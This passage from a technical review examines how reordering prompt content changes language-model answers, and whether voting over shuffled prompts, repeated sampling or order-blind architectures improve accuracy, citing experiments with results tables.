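| Task | What changed places | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
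|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two sentences mean the same | The two sentences | 0.74 to 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.67 |
| Pick the answer a person would prefer | The two answers | 0.53 to 0.50 | 0.56 to 0.51 |
| Pick the passage most relevant to a query | The passages | 0.49 to 0.45 | 0.48 to 0.43 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. On the passage task, GPT-4o's score still fell from 0.48 to 0.44 with five examples. Two further tests shuffled multiple-choice options and had mixed results. Guan and colleagues conclude that longer inputs are more vulnerable, which fits the table, but the tasks differ in much more than length. GPT-4o mini's answers may also have changed even though its score stayed at 0.67, because changes that raise the score can offset changes that lower it.

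In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question eight times, with the worked examples or retrieved documents before it in a different random order each time. The sentences within the question were not shuffled. They sorted the questions by whether Llama-3.2-3B answered them correctly in every order, in only some orders, or in none. They describe the proportion answered correctly in only some orders as very high.

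They also report a consistency rate, the agreement among the eight answers averaged over all questions. Agreement on a question is lowest, at 12.5%, when all eight answers differ, so an average of 56.8% means that at least 49% of the questions (43.2 divided by 87.5) drew more than one answer. The last column below applies this reasoning to each task. For sentiment, which has only two labels, the lowest agreement is 50%. The figures are for Llama-3.2-3B after ordinary training on the task.

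| Task | What changed places | Accuracy | Agreement | Questions with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 16 examples | 89.5% | 99.1% | at least 2% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 5 documents | 73.7% | 89.0% | at least 13% |
| Questions with search results (SearchQA) | 5 documents | 58.7% | 81.2% | at least 21% |
| Maths problems (CM17K) | 4 examples | 15.1% | 70.5% | at least 34% |
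| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 4 examples | 22.9% | 56.8% | at least 49% |

Sampling may account for some of this disagreement, but half is still surprisingly high for GSM8K, where the reordered examples were other problems and contained no facts the model needed to solve the one it was given.

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) is the newest of these experiments and reports the largest effects. The researchers gave 15 models a batch of 2,000 short items, 1,100 from one category and 900 from another, and asked which category was more common. In one task the items were pieces of text with a positive or negative sentiment, and in another they were arithmetic problems with an odd or even answer. Every item was easy, because the researchers kept only those that two of the models classified correctly when shown each item alone. A model that classified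 90% of the items correctly and counted them would get the majority wrong about once in a billion batches.

Each batch appeared in seven arrangements. One was random, four put the majority items at the start, at the end, in the middle or at both ends, and two were milder versions that mixed the categories. Every model was at least 40 points more accurate in its best arrangement than in its worst. The gap was about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, 40 points, and the highest overall accuracy, 81.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 gave no usable answer about nine times in ten, often because they reached the output limit, so their gaps are based on few runs. Most models did best with the majority items first, and more than half did worst with them in the middle.

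The models' written reasoning suggests that they may make mistakes because they don't work through the whole batch. The researchers read 222 pieces of reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning of the batch and typically stopped within the first 200. Across four models, only 30 runs mentioned all 2,000 items, and 29 of those reached the correct answer. This evidence is indirect, because written reasoning can be an incomplete record of what a model computes. Telling the models to consider every item or to count in groups did not consistently improve the results.

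Suppose a model counted only the first 200 items. It would always be right if the majority items came first and always wrong if the minority items did. In a random order, the first 200 would favour the true majority about 92% of the time. The 40-point gaps compare arrangements that random shuffling would almost never produce. These gaps matter for users whose items are already sorted, such as product reviews arranged by rating. One random shuffle would remove most of that risk, and a majority vote over several shuffles would remove nearly all of the rest.

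None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or a Claude Fable model, so it is still unknown how sensitive the strongest current reasoning models are to input order. The existing results suggest that the answer depends on the task. GPT-4-turbo did much better on reordered school problems than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the far newer Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed badly on some arrangements of a long batch.

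### Causal attention

Language models use attention to combine information from different tokens. In most models attention is causal, so each token's internal representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A later sentence does not change the representations of earlier ones, even when it adds something relevant. Reordering the sentences in a prompt therefore changes the representations before the model begins its answer.

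In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy over four sets of questions was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. With the passage last, the models did about as well as they did with no passage at all.

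One rival explanation was that a model may have seen more training examples with the passage first. Ok and Lee compared nine models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The accuracy gap between the two orders was 14.7 points before tuning and 14.1 after. Showing the models five examples with the passage last improved their accuracy in that format by only 3.1 points. These results make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but they are weaker evidence against a cause in the earlier and much larger stage of training, in which passages may also have come before questions more often than after.

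Ok and Lee also tested whether a long passage made the models forget the options. The models correctly repeated the options when asked 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first, so forgetting can't explain the gap.

Models without causal attention provide stronger evidence. Flan-T5, in which every prompt token can attend to every other, had a gap of only 2.3 points. BERT and similar models had almost no gap, as did Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model in which tokens can also attend to later ones. FalconMamba-7B doesn't use standard attention but still processes text strictly from left to right, and its gap was 18.5 points. The common factor among models with large gaps seems to be that they process earlier text without using later text, whatever the mechanism.

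Ok and Lee then changed how information flowed inside the 21 models. When the passage came first, they blocked the options from drawing on it, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came last, they replaced the options' representations with those from the passage-first version, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. The last two changes each closed roughly half of the gap between the two orders, so causal attention clearly contributes to the effect, but these results don't show that it accounts for all of it.

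If the options' representations lack information from the passage, written reasoning should help, because its tokens come after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. Asking the 21 models to think step by step reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with its built-in thinking turned off, had a gap of 11.8 points, which fell to 2.0 when it reasoned in writing. These results are the best available reason to expect less order sensitivity from current models that always reason before answering. But the passages were fairly short, and the long-batch experiment shows that a model can reason in writing and still leave out most of the input.

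Ok and Lee moved whole blocks of text, so applying their explanation to shuffled sentences is an inference. The explanation fits the library problem, where a model that reads the fact about the cookbooks before the one about the atlases has to combine them later. Yao and colleagues added shuffled problems to the training set and found that training also affects how well a model does this. The shuffled-prompt vote always leaves the question at the end, so it avoids the worse of Ok and Lee's two arrangements.

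### When shuffling helps or makes little difference

Shuffling sometimes improves a score for a reason that has little to do with better reasoning. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) uses puzzles about witnesses. In one of them, Alice says the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say Alice is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. A witness should be believed unless a credible witness says they are lying. The question is whether to believe that the train is late. The answer is no, because Dan discredits Charlie but nobody discredits Bob.

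The correct answer was "yes" in under 9% of the 2,540 puzzles. Their published figures imply the following results for two of the models:

| | GPT-4o, original order | GPT-4o, shuffled | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| Share of answers that were "yes" | 56% | 29% | 18% | 8% |
| Accuracy when "yes" was correct | 95% | 76% | 79% | 35% |
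| Accuracy when "no" was correct | 48% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Matthews correlation | 24 | 32 | 49 | 32 |

(The paper's table for the original order has the headings for two of its measures, recall and precision, the wrong way round. Only the opposite reading fits its accuracy figures.)

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 23 points largely because it answered "yes" less often on a test where "yes" was usually wrong. Steging and colleagues suggest that it tended to accept the first statement in the prompt, which in the original order was always the claim in question. On the puzzle about the train, GPT-4o answered "yes" when Alice's statement came first and "no" when Dan's did.

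Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy also rose slightly, although it now missed most of the puzzles whose answer was "yes". Its Matthews correlation, which accounts for errors on both "yes" and "no" puzzles, fell from 49 to 32, on a scale where 100 means perfect answers and 0 means answers unrelated to the truth. On yes-or-no questions, the majority answer across shuffled prompts might likewise change because the new orders favour a different default answer, even if the model reasons no better about the facts.

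Order can also matter much less once a model has worked through a problem. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected the written reasoning of three models, shuffled its lines, and made each model give a final answer immediately. These are the accuracies before and after shuffling:

| Task | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 78.0% to 78.0% | 91.3% to 90.9% | 88.7% to 89.7% |
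| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 58.1% to 55.6% | 71.2% to 71.2% | 78.8% to 78.8% |
| Competitive programming (CodeElo) | 55.9% to 46.3% | 50.3% to 43.4% | 63.5% to 61.0% |

Their summary reports a loss of less than half a point. That is true of the maths results, but two of the models lost 7 and 10 points on programming. This isn't surprising, because the lines of a program have to be in the right order.

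A finished chain of reasoning usually contains the answer, and finding it there is much easier than solving the problem. To measure this effect, the researchers hid every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's maths reasoning. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, and only slightly further, to 71.3%, when they also shuffled the lines. The intermediate results were apparently enough to solve most of the problems, in any order. This suggests that shuffling reduces accuracy most when a model still has to derive those results from the prompt. Shuffling the prompt before the model reasons is therefore a much harder test than shuffling the reasoning afterwards.

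Tao found that more accurate models tended to represent different orders more distinctly. To measure this, Tao averaged each model's representations of 100 problems in each order, then compared the distance between these averages with the variation between problems in the same order. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains of facts, 0.73 with seven irrelevant chains, and 0.62 for three-step problems.

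Larger models tend to be more accurate, so Tao also adjusted for size. The relationship remained clear for the two-step problems but became inconclusive for the three-step ones. The measure may also reflect superficial traces of position that the model doesn't use in its reasoning. Inspecting a model's representations therefore cannot replace comparing its answers.

### From a model's order sensitivity to a single answer

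If reordering a prompt without changing its meaning changes the model's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a user can know this without an answer key. Agreement also sets an upper limit on accuracy. All correct votes go to the same answer, so their share can't exceed the share of votes for the most common answer. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, agreement on GSM8K was 56.8%, so accuracy could not be higher than that. It was 22.9%, which shows that the limit can be far above the actual accuracy.

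Making a model less sensitive to order doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on eight shuffled versions of each CM17K problem, its agreement rose from 70.5% to 77.1% while its accuracy fell from 15.1% to 10.0%. They then developed a training method that rewards correct answers across different orders. On SearchQA, this raised agreement from 81.2% to 84.7% and accuracy from 58.7% to 62.5%, but on CM17K it left both almost unchanged.

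An average over many questions also leaves a user uncertain about any particular one. GPT-3.5-turbo was right in both orders on 96 of the 220 school problems, wrong in both on 54, and right in only one on 70. Someone with a single answer from the model can't tell which group the problem belongs to. If they asked again in the second order, the two answers would differ on all 70 mixed cases, but they still wouldn't know which answer to keep. The original order gave the right answer in 52 of those cases and the new order in 18. Asking twice would also reveal an error on any of the 54 problems where the two wrong answers differed, but if the model gave the same wrong answer twice, the user couldn't distinguish that problem from the 96 it got right.

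## Experiments that vote over shuffled inputs

When a model's answer changes with the order of the prompt, one way to choose an answer is to take a vote over many orders. To show that shuffling improves the choice, an experiment has to compare this vote with a vote over the same number of answers to the unshuffled prompt. Beating a single call isn't enough, because self-consistency, which votes over repeated answers to the same prompt, already does that on many tasks.

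A limited literature search found no experiment that makes this comparison by shuffling the sentences of an ordinary prompt. Researchers have instead shuffled lists of search results, batches of questions, words to be sorted, the links of a network and the options of multiple-choice questions. Some also combined the answers by methods other than voting, or left out the unshuffled control.

### Early designs

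In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed permutation self-consistency for tasks in which a model ranks a list, such as search results by relevance. They shuffled the list several times, kept the instructions fixed and collected one ranking per order. Two long rankings seldom match exactly, so counting votes would be of little use. Their method instead computes the ranking with the smallest total distance from those collected, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite order. Unlike the shuffled-prompt vote, this method shuffles the items to be ranked rather than facts, and it may produce a ranking that the model never gave.

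In *BatchPrompt* (2023), Lin and colleagues put many questions into one prompt to make fewer model calls. Because an answer could depend on its question's position in the batch, they reordered the batch several times and took a majority vote on each question. They counted votes as in a shuffled-prompt vote, but reordering the batch changes only each question's position and neighbours, not the order of the sentences within it.

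In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) permuted the options of multiple-choice questions and showed that the worst order can push a good model's accuracy below random guessing. They also tried taking the majority answer across orders, which helped one model and hurt another.

A vote can have opposite effects on two models because it makes easy questions easier and hard questions harder. Call a question easy for a model if the model's modal answer is correct, and hard if it is wrong. A vote over all orders gains the orders in which the model failed an easy question, and loses the orders in which it got a hard one right. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 questions:

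| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60, each right in 70% of orders | 20, each right in 90% of orders |
| Hard questions | 40, never right | 80, each right in 30% of orders, with one wrong option chosen in 50% |
| Accuracy with one random order | 42% | 42% |
| Accuracy with a vote over all orders | 60% | 20% |

The two models get the same score when each question is asked in one random order, so their scores can't be used to tell which model would benefit from a vote over several orders.

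*MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a variant that adds probabilities instead of counting votes. A model predicts a label from worked examples in its prompt five times, with the examples or their features in a different order each time. The method sums the probabilities the model gave each label and returns the label with the highest total. A label that narrowly wins in one order therefore counts for less than a label the model was nearly certain of. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it suits short labels better than answers that follow long reasoning.

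### Sorting shuffled words

In the most informative comparison so far, Li and Li asked Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to sort lists of 16 words, keeping any repeats. They called the model 16 times per list at a temperature of 0.7. The control used the same word order for every call, while the other arm shuffled the words before each call. Shuffling the words doesn't change the correct sorted list.

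On 256 lists, shuffling raised plurality accuracy from 57.4% to 78.5%. It corrected the result on 74 lists and made it wrong on 20. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 14 to 28 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Single-call accuracy changed by only −0.2 points, so the model got no better at sorting, but its mistakes became less repetitive. The most common wrong answer received an average of 2.8 of the 16 votes instead of 4.0, and each list drew about two more distinct wrong answers. The gain probably came from this change, since a correct answer is more likely to win when the wrong answers split the vote, though shuffling may have affected the answers in other ways too.

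A comparison with the smaller Qwen3.5-2B supports the same conclusion. With unshuffled lists, the 4B model was 12 points more accurate per call, yet its plurality accuracy was 8 points lower (57.4% against 65.6%). Li and Li treat this reversal as inconclusive after correcting for multiple tests. But the larger model clearly repeated its mistakes more, with its most common wrong answer averaging 4.0 votes against 1.8 for the smaller model. Shuffling helped the larger model by 21 points and the smaller one by about 7. We would expect this pattern if shuffling mainly breaks up repeated mistakes, though two models are thin evidence.

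Raising the temperature can break them up as well. Li and Li also sampled answers to the unshuffled lists at a temperature of 1.0, and later repeated the experiment on 384 fresh lists:

| How the 16 answers were produced | Vote, first 256 lists | Vote, 384 fresh lists | Single call, fresh lists | Vote after discarding invalid answers, fresh lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, temperature 0.7 | 57.4% | 59.6% | 33.4% | 89.1% |
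| Shuffled, temperature 0.7 | 78.5% | 74.2% | 32.3% | 92.2% |
| Original order, temperature 1.0 | 74.2% | 76.6% | 36.5% | 92.4% |

Shuffling did slightly better on the first lists, and the higher temperature did slightly better on the fresh ones. The higher temperature also made single calls more accurate on the fresh lists, so it did more than spread out the errors. Shuffling gained more on the 77 fresh lists that contained a repeated word (24.7 points against 13.0), while the higher temperature gained more on the other 307 (17.9 points against 12.1). Li and Li report this split only as a description, and confirming it would require another experiment.

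The sorting experiments didn't include shuffled lists at a temperature of 1.0, so they can't show whether the effects of shuffling and a higher temperature add to each other. This gap is important because some leading models now accept only that temperature, so their users already get the variety that the 0.7 control lacked.

The last column of the table shows a third method, discarding invalid answers before the vote, which worked better than either of the others. A valid answer must contain exactly the 16 words in the prompt. This filter removed 85% of the wrong answers in the shuffled arm and none of the correct ones. With it, the unshuffled votes reached 89.1%, well above shuffling alone, and shuffling then added only about 3 points. If the prompt alone can rule out many wrong answers, checking for them helps more than shuffling.

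Li and Li also tried a policy that used more shuffled lists only if early answers suggested a problem. It started with eight answers to the original list and two to shuffled versions. If either of those two disagreed with the leading answer or was unreadable, the last six calls used shuffled lists. Otherwise, they used the original. On the 256 lists, the policy scored 3.5 points below sampling at a constant temperature of 1.0, but the difference was too uncertain to show which was better.

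### Shuffled links and shuffled options

Another of Li and Li's tasks comes closest to shuffling stated facts. The model reads a list of 48 one-way links between 16 points, with the length of each link, and has to find the shortest route from one point to another. Like the sentences of the library problem, each link makes sense on its own, so the list can come in any order.

Shuffling the links barely changed plurality accuracy, which went from 92.4% to 92.2%, a difference of one network in 384. The correct route appeared among the 16 unshuffled answers for 94.3% of the networks, so even a perfect way of choosing between those answers would have added less than two points. More than half the replies were unusable, often because they ran out of space, and few of the others gave a wrong route, so there were almost no votes for wrong answers that shuffling could reduce.

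Raising the temperature to 1.0 on this task increased the share of unusable replies from 56% to 65% and lowered plurality accuracy to 85.2%. Shuffling is a less harmful way to add variety when a model already often fails to finish its answers.

The multiple-choice results are less clear. Li and Li used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options, and shuffled the options separately for each of 16 calls:

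| Questions | Temperature | Original order | Shuffled | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 256 | 0.7 | 75.4% | 81.6% | +6.25 (3.1 to 9.8) |
| 384 fresh | 0.7 | 73.7% | 76.3% | +2.6 (−0.3 to 5.5) |
| 768 fresh | 0.7 | 74.7% | 75.0% | +0.26 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| The same 768 | 1.0 | 74.5% | 74.0% | −0.52 (−2.5 to 1.4) |

Neither fresh set showed a clear benefit. Across the three tests at 0.7, the net gain was 28 questions out of 1,408, or 2 points, but 16 of the 28 came from the first and smallest set. That set also had the strictest screening. Its filter for questions that mention option letters removed about a third of the candidates, including some that merely used the word "a". Li and Li warn that the sets differ too much to treat the shrinking gains as a trend. The largest test, which is still the best single guide, found an effect close to zero.

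Shuffling did make the wrong answers on those 768 questions more varied, reducing the wrong-answer collision from 0.122 to 0.109 at a temperature of 0.7, but accuracy did not change. Another measurement, from the 384-item sets, may explain why. Li and Li took the most common wrong answer from eight unshuffled calls and counted how often it came back in eight more. For word lists, it made up 14.7% of the new answers with the order unchanged and 6.9% with the words shuffled. For multiple-choice questions, the figures were 42.8% and 35.0%. Shuffling lowered the share by 7.8 points in both cases, but a wrong answer with 35% of the votes is harder to outvote than one with 7%. A word list has an enormous number of possible wrong answers, while a multiple-choice question has at most nine, and often only one or two are tempting.

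Shuffling can have a large effect on individual questions, in either direction. In a separate test with 128 MMLU-Pro questions, Li and Li stopped each 16-call vote after 8 calls and again after 12, which gave 256 unfinished votes. They then predicted what would happen if the remaining calls used shuffled options instead of the original order. For 224 of the unfinished votes, they predicted practically no difference and observed none. In about half of all 256, the calls already made had settled the result. For another 12, shuffling raised the chance of a correct result by an average of 36 percentage points, and for 6 it lowered the chance by 39. The predictions were good, but each needed the answer key and 256 earlier answers per arm, which a user with one question doesn't have.

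### One more order or one more repeat

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, compared reordering with repetition more directly. They gave the same 7,000 multiple-choice questions to each of two groups of five models, one with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and the other with models of 14 to 32 billion. They counted a question as disputed if no more than three of the five models in a group agreed on an answer. There were 2,027 disputed questions for the smaller models and 1,196 for the larger ones.

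Every model then answered the disputed questions once more, either with the same prompt or with the options in a different order. The researchers combined the models' probabilities from the new and earlier answers rather than counting votes. The gains below are in points over all 7,000 questions. The last two columns measure how well a model's consistency predicts whether its first answer was right. They give the chance that a correct answer was more stable than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

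| Extra call | Gain, smaller models | Gain, larger models | Stability as a sign of correctness, smaller | The same, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, greedy decoding | +0.37 | +0.26 | 0.614 | 0.641 |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | −0.05 | +0.30 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Options reversed | +0.81 | +0.39 | 0.656 | 0.645 |
| Options shuffled (three tries) | +0.40 to +1.05 | +0.58 to +0.64 | 0.642 to 0.649 | 0.643 to 0.653 |

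In both groups, every reordered prompt raised accuracy more than either kind of repeat did. The differences are a few dozen questions at most, and the researchers give no error margins for them.

The last two columns matter more for a robustness check. Among the smaller models, an answer that stayed the same when the options were reordered was a somewhat better sign of correctness than one that stayed the same when the question was repeated. Among the larger models, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.645 for reversed options against 0.641 for repeating the question). A user could apparently learn much of what a shuffle shows by sending the same prompt again.

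Xiong and colleagues also tried a version that kept only the two leading options. On disputed questions, first answers that stayed the same under both this change and the reversal were right 60.5% of the time in the smaller group and 58.6% in the larger, so about four in ten were still wrong. First answers that changed both times were right 20.3% and 22.7% of the time. These questions were unusually difficult, chosen because five models disagreed about them, so stable answers to ordinary questions should be right more often.

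This experiment resembles the shuffled-prompt vote less than Li and Li's does, because it reorders options, pools five different models and uses one or two extra views instead of many. Its advantage is that it compares reordering with a repetition control that used nearly the same number of tokens.

### When the new versions are worse

Varying the prompt has a drawback if the new prompts are worse than the old one. Nitarach (2026) tested this in *Model Capability Dominates* on 50 olympiad-level problems from a mathematics competition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times at a temperature of 1.0, and a vote weighted towards confident attempts chose the answer. Over 21 runs with one prompt, the average score was 39.3 out of 50, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

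Nitarach then replaced some of the eight prompts with ones that suggested other strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards. Mixes with three, five and six replacements scored 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but each mix ran only once, and all three scores lie within one standard deviation of the baseline. Another configuration scored 41, 38 and 34 on three runs, so a difference of a point or two from a single run is very weak evidence. It is safer to conclude only that varied prompts brought no visible benefit on top of a high temperature. The choice of model mattered far more, since the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same number of attempts.

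Nitarach varied the strategy, not the order, so the scores don't directly measure the effect of shuffling, but the explanation for them may still apply to it. The three other strategies scored 37, 39 and 36 when each was used for all eight attempts, which suggests they were slightly weaker than the original prompt. Mixing them in would make the errors more varied but also more frequent.

Shuffling a well-written problem could also lower single-call accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same when Li and Li shuffled lists of words, but those words had no helpful order to begin with. Chen and colleagues found that all four models they tested reasoned best when the rules came in the order of the proof, and people who write problems tend to put facts in the order a reader needs them. For such a prompt, most shuffles are harder than the original. Voting would then help only if it gained more from scattered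 errors than it lost in single-call accuracy, and none of these experiments tests whether it does.

### Models that cannot see the order

Voting over shuffled prompts averages out the effects of order. Some researchers have instead removed those effects from the model itself, so that one call is enough.

The order of a prompt affects a language model in two ways, through causal attention and through the position number of each token. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) changed both with a method called Set-Based Prompting. The user marks parts of the prompt as interchangeable. These parts all start from the same position number, and none can attend to another. Attention computes a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. The researchers proved that these changes make the output independent of the order of the marked parts.

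The method works on an already trained model. In multiple-choice tests, it usually changed performance no more than reordering the options would have. Brown and McIlroy (2025) point out in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that a model hasn't seen inputs in this format during training and can lose accuracy on them. They found that further training with the format significantly improved accuracy, including on two question sets they hadn't used for training.

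*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) combined a similar change with training. It also dropped causal attention within the prompt, so a token can draw on later text as well as earlier text, but a token in one interchangeable part can't draw on the other interchangeable parts. This restriction is needed to keep each part's words together. Suppose one prompt describes Paris as great and London as awful, and another does the opposite. If the two descriptions shared position numbers and every word could draw on every other, the model would process both prompts identically, because nothing would link each adjective to its city.

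They compared Set-LLM with ordinary versions of five models that had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, training both versions on the same data. These are averages over the five models:

| Question set | Options | Orders in the vote | Ordinary model, right in every order | Ordinary model, one random order | Ordinary model, vote | Set-LLM, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 2 | 81.2% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
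| SIQA | 3 | 6 | 69.0% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 24 | 46.1% | 70.1% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 24 of 120 | 72.9% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 82.1% |

Voting helped most on ARC-Challenge, where order mattered most. It couldn't help on PIQA, because a question with two options has only two orders. If the model answers differently in each, the vote ties and a random draw settles it. The draw is right half the time, and the model was right in one of the two orders, so the expected accuracy stays the same. This holds for any vote over two orders, including a shuffled-prompt vote.

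Set-LLM beat the vote in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Ignoring the order accounts for only part of this advantage. For Gemma 2B, the researchers also trained a version without causal attention, which could draw on later text but still see the order of the options. In a single run, it improved on the ordinary model by about half as much as Set-LLM did. Ok and Lee traced part of the order effect to causal attention, so it makes sense that removing it helps by itself.

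*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compares voting and order-blind designs on the same basis. A decision model reads a question with its options and gives each option a probability, without writing any reasoning. Such models can be very sensitive to the order of the options when there are many. When a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every tested order, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151.

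The researchers trained their own small decision model and averaged its probabilities over several random orders. They also gave it tree attention, which isolates the options from each other much as Set-Based Prompting does. Over seven question sets, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Right every time the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 67.9% | 57.5% |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 61.3% |
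| Average over 4 random orders | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 65.2% |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Averaging over eight orders improved accuracy by less than a point. It improved stability far more, but a different draw of eight orders could still produce a different answer. Sampling from the model can't explain these changes, because the model computes its probabilities in a single pass. Two people who run the same shuffled-prompt vote on the same question can therefore get different winners, especially if they use few orders.

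Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of orders matters. On MMLU-Pro, they compared eight random orders with ten rotations, in which the options move in a circle so that each takes every position once. The rotations left slightly more order sensitivity despite the extra calls, 8.7 points against 7.8. A rotation keeps most neighbours together, which may preserve whatever misled the model. The researchers also tried two corrections for a general preference for certain positions. Neither reduced the sensitivity, which suggests that the order effect differs from question to question.

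Order-blind designs are harder to apply to facts than to options. A model can judge each option largely without the others, but it often has to combine facts, as in the library problem. Under Set-Based Prompting, the model would process each of that problem's sentences separately and have to connect them all when it reached the question or began to reason in writing. When Liu and colleagues tried a design that also isolated the options from the question, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 60.5%. Egressy and Stühmer suggest sets of documents and lists of network links as further uses, but all their tests are multiple-choice. Most users couldn't try these designs on a leading commercial model because they require access to its internal workings.

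Making a model insensitive to input order also removes the information in a split vote. With greedy decoding, such a model gives the same answer in every order, whether that answer is right or wrong. Set-LLM averaged 73.6% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, so it gave the same wrong answer in every order on more than a quarter of the questions.

Egressy and Stühmer compared vote counts with accuracy for Gemma 2B, an ordinary model, and found that answers with more votes were right more often on average, although the relationship was less clear on CommonsenseQA. When the ordinary model's majority answer was wrong, Set-LLM gave the same wrong answer only about half the time on three of the four question sets. A second model with a different design could therefore expose many errors that a vote over orders had missed.

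## Records of repeated answers: how often agreement is wrong

Several researchers have studied majority voting without shuffling. They send a model the same prompt many times, measure how much its answers agree, and check the answers against an answer key. These studies show how often a clear majority is wrong, but they can't show what reordering the prompt's sentences adds.

### Strong majorities on hard questions

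The largest of these records is the set of 265,000 answers analysed in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant asked each assigned question 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

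The table covers the science questions, and each result is a set of 50 answers to one question. The last column is derived from the others and is approximate.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer correct | Results with at least 80% agreement | Correct among those | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% |
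| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% |

In every row, a majority of at least 80% was more likely to be correct than a smaller one. But GPT-4.1, which had the highest agreement, also had the smallest difference between the last two columns. When at least 40 of its 50 calls agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

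The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison using one prompt, recording the model versions, and collecting 20 answers to each of 48 questions. Average agreement was again 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, and both models were right on 48% of the questions. Some answer keys may be wrong, so a few of the majority answers counted as wrong may be right.

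A smaller test of Anthropic's models used the same 48 questions and 10 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. This error rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected 64 answers to each of the 198 science questions from two small open models, at a temperature of 0.7. These are the shares of questions on which the most common answer was correct:

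| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 questions |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 questions | 33.3% of 84 questions |
| 75% or more | 52.5% of 59 questions | 28.6% of 35 questions |

Qwen was clearly more accurate on the questions where its answers agreed most, although 28 of those 59 majority answers were still wrong. Llama appears to have been least accurate in its highest-agreement group, but that group has only 35 questions, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. A single answer from Llama was right 27.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When a model is that weak on a test, agreement among its answers does not seem to indicate whether they are correct.

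### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Bahuguna also compared the accuracy of a 64-answer vote with that of a single answer on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

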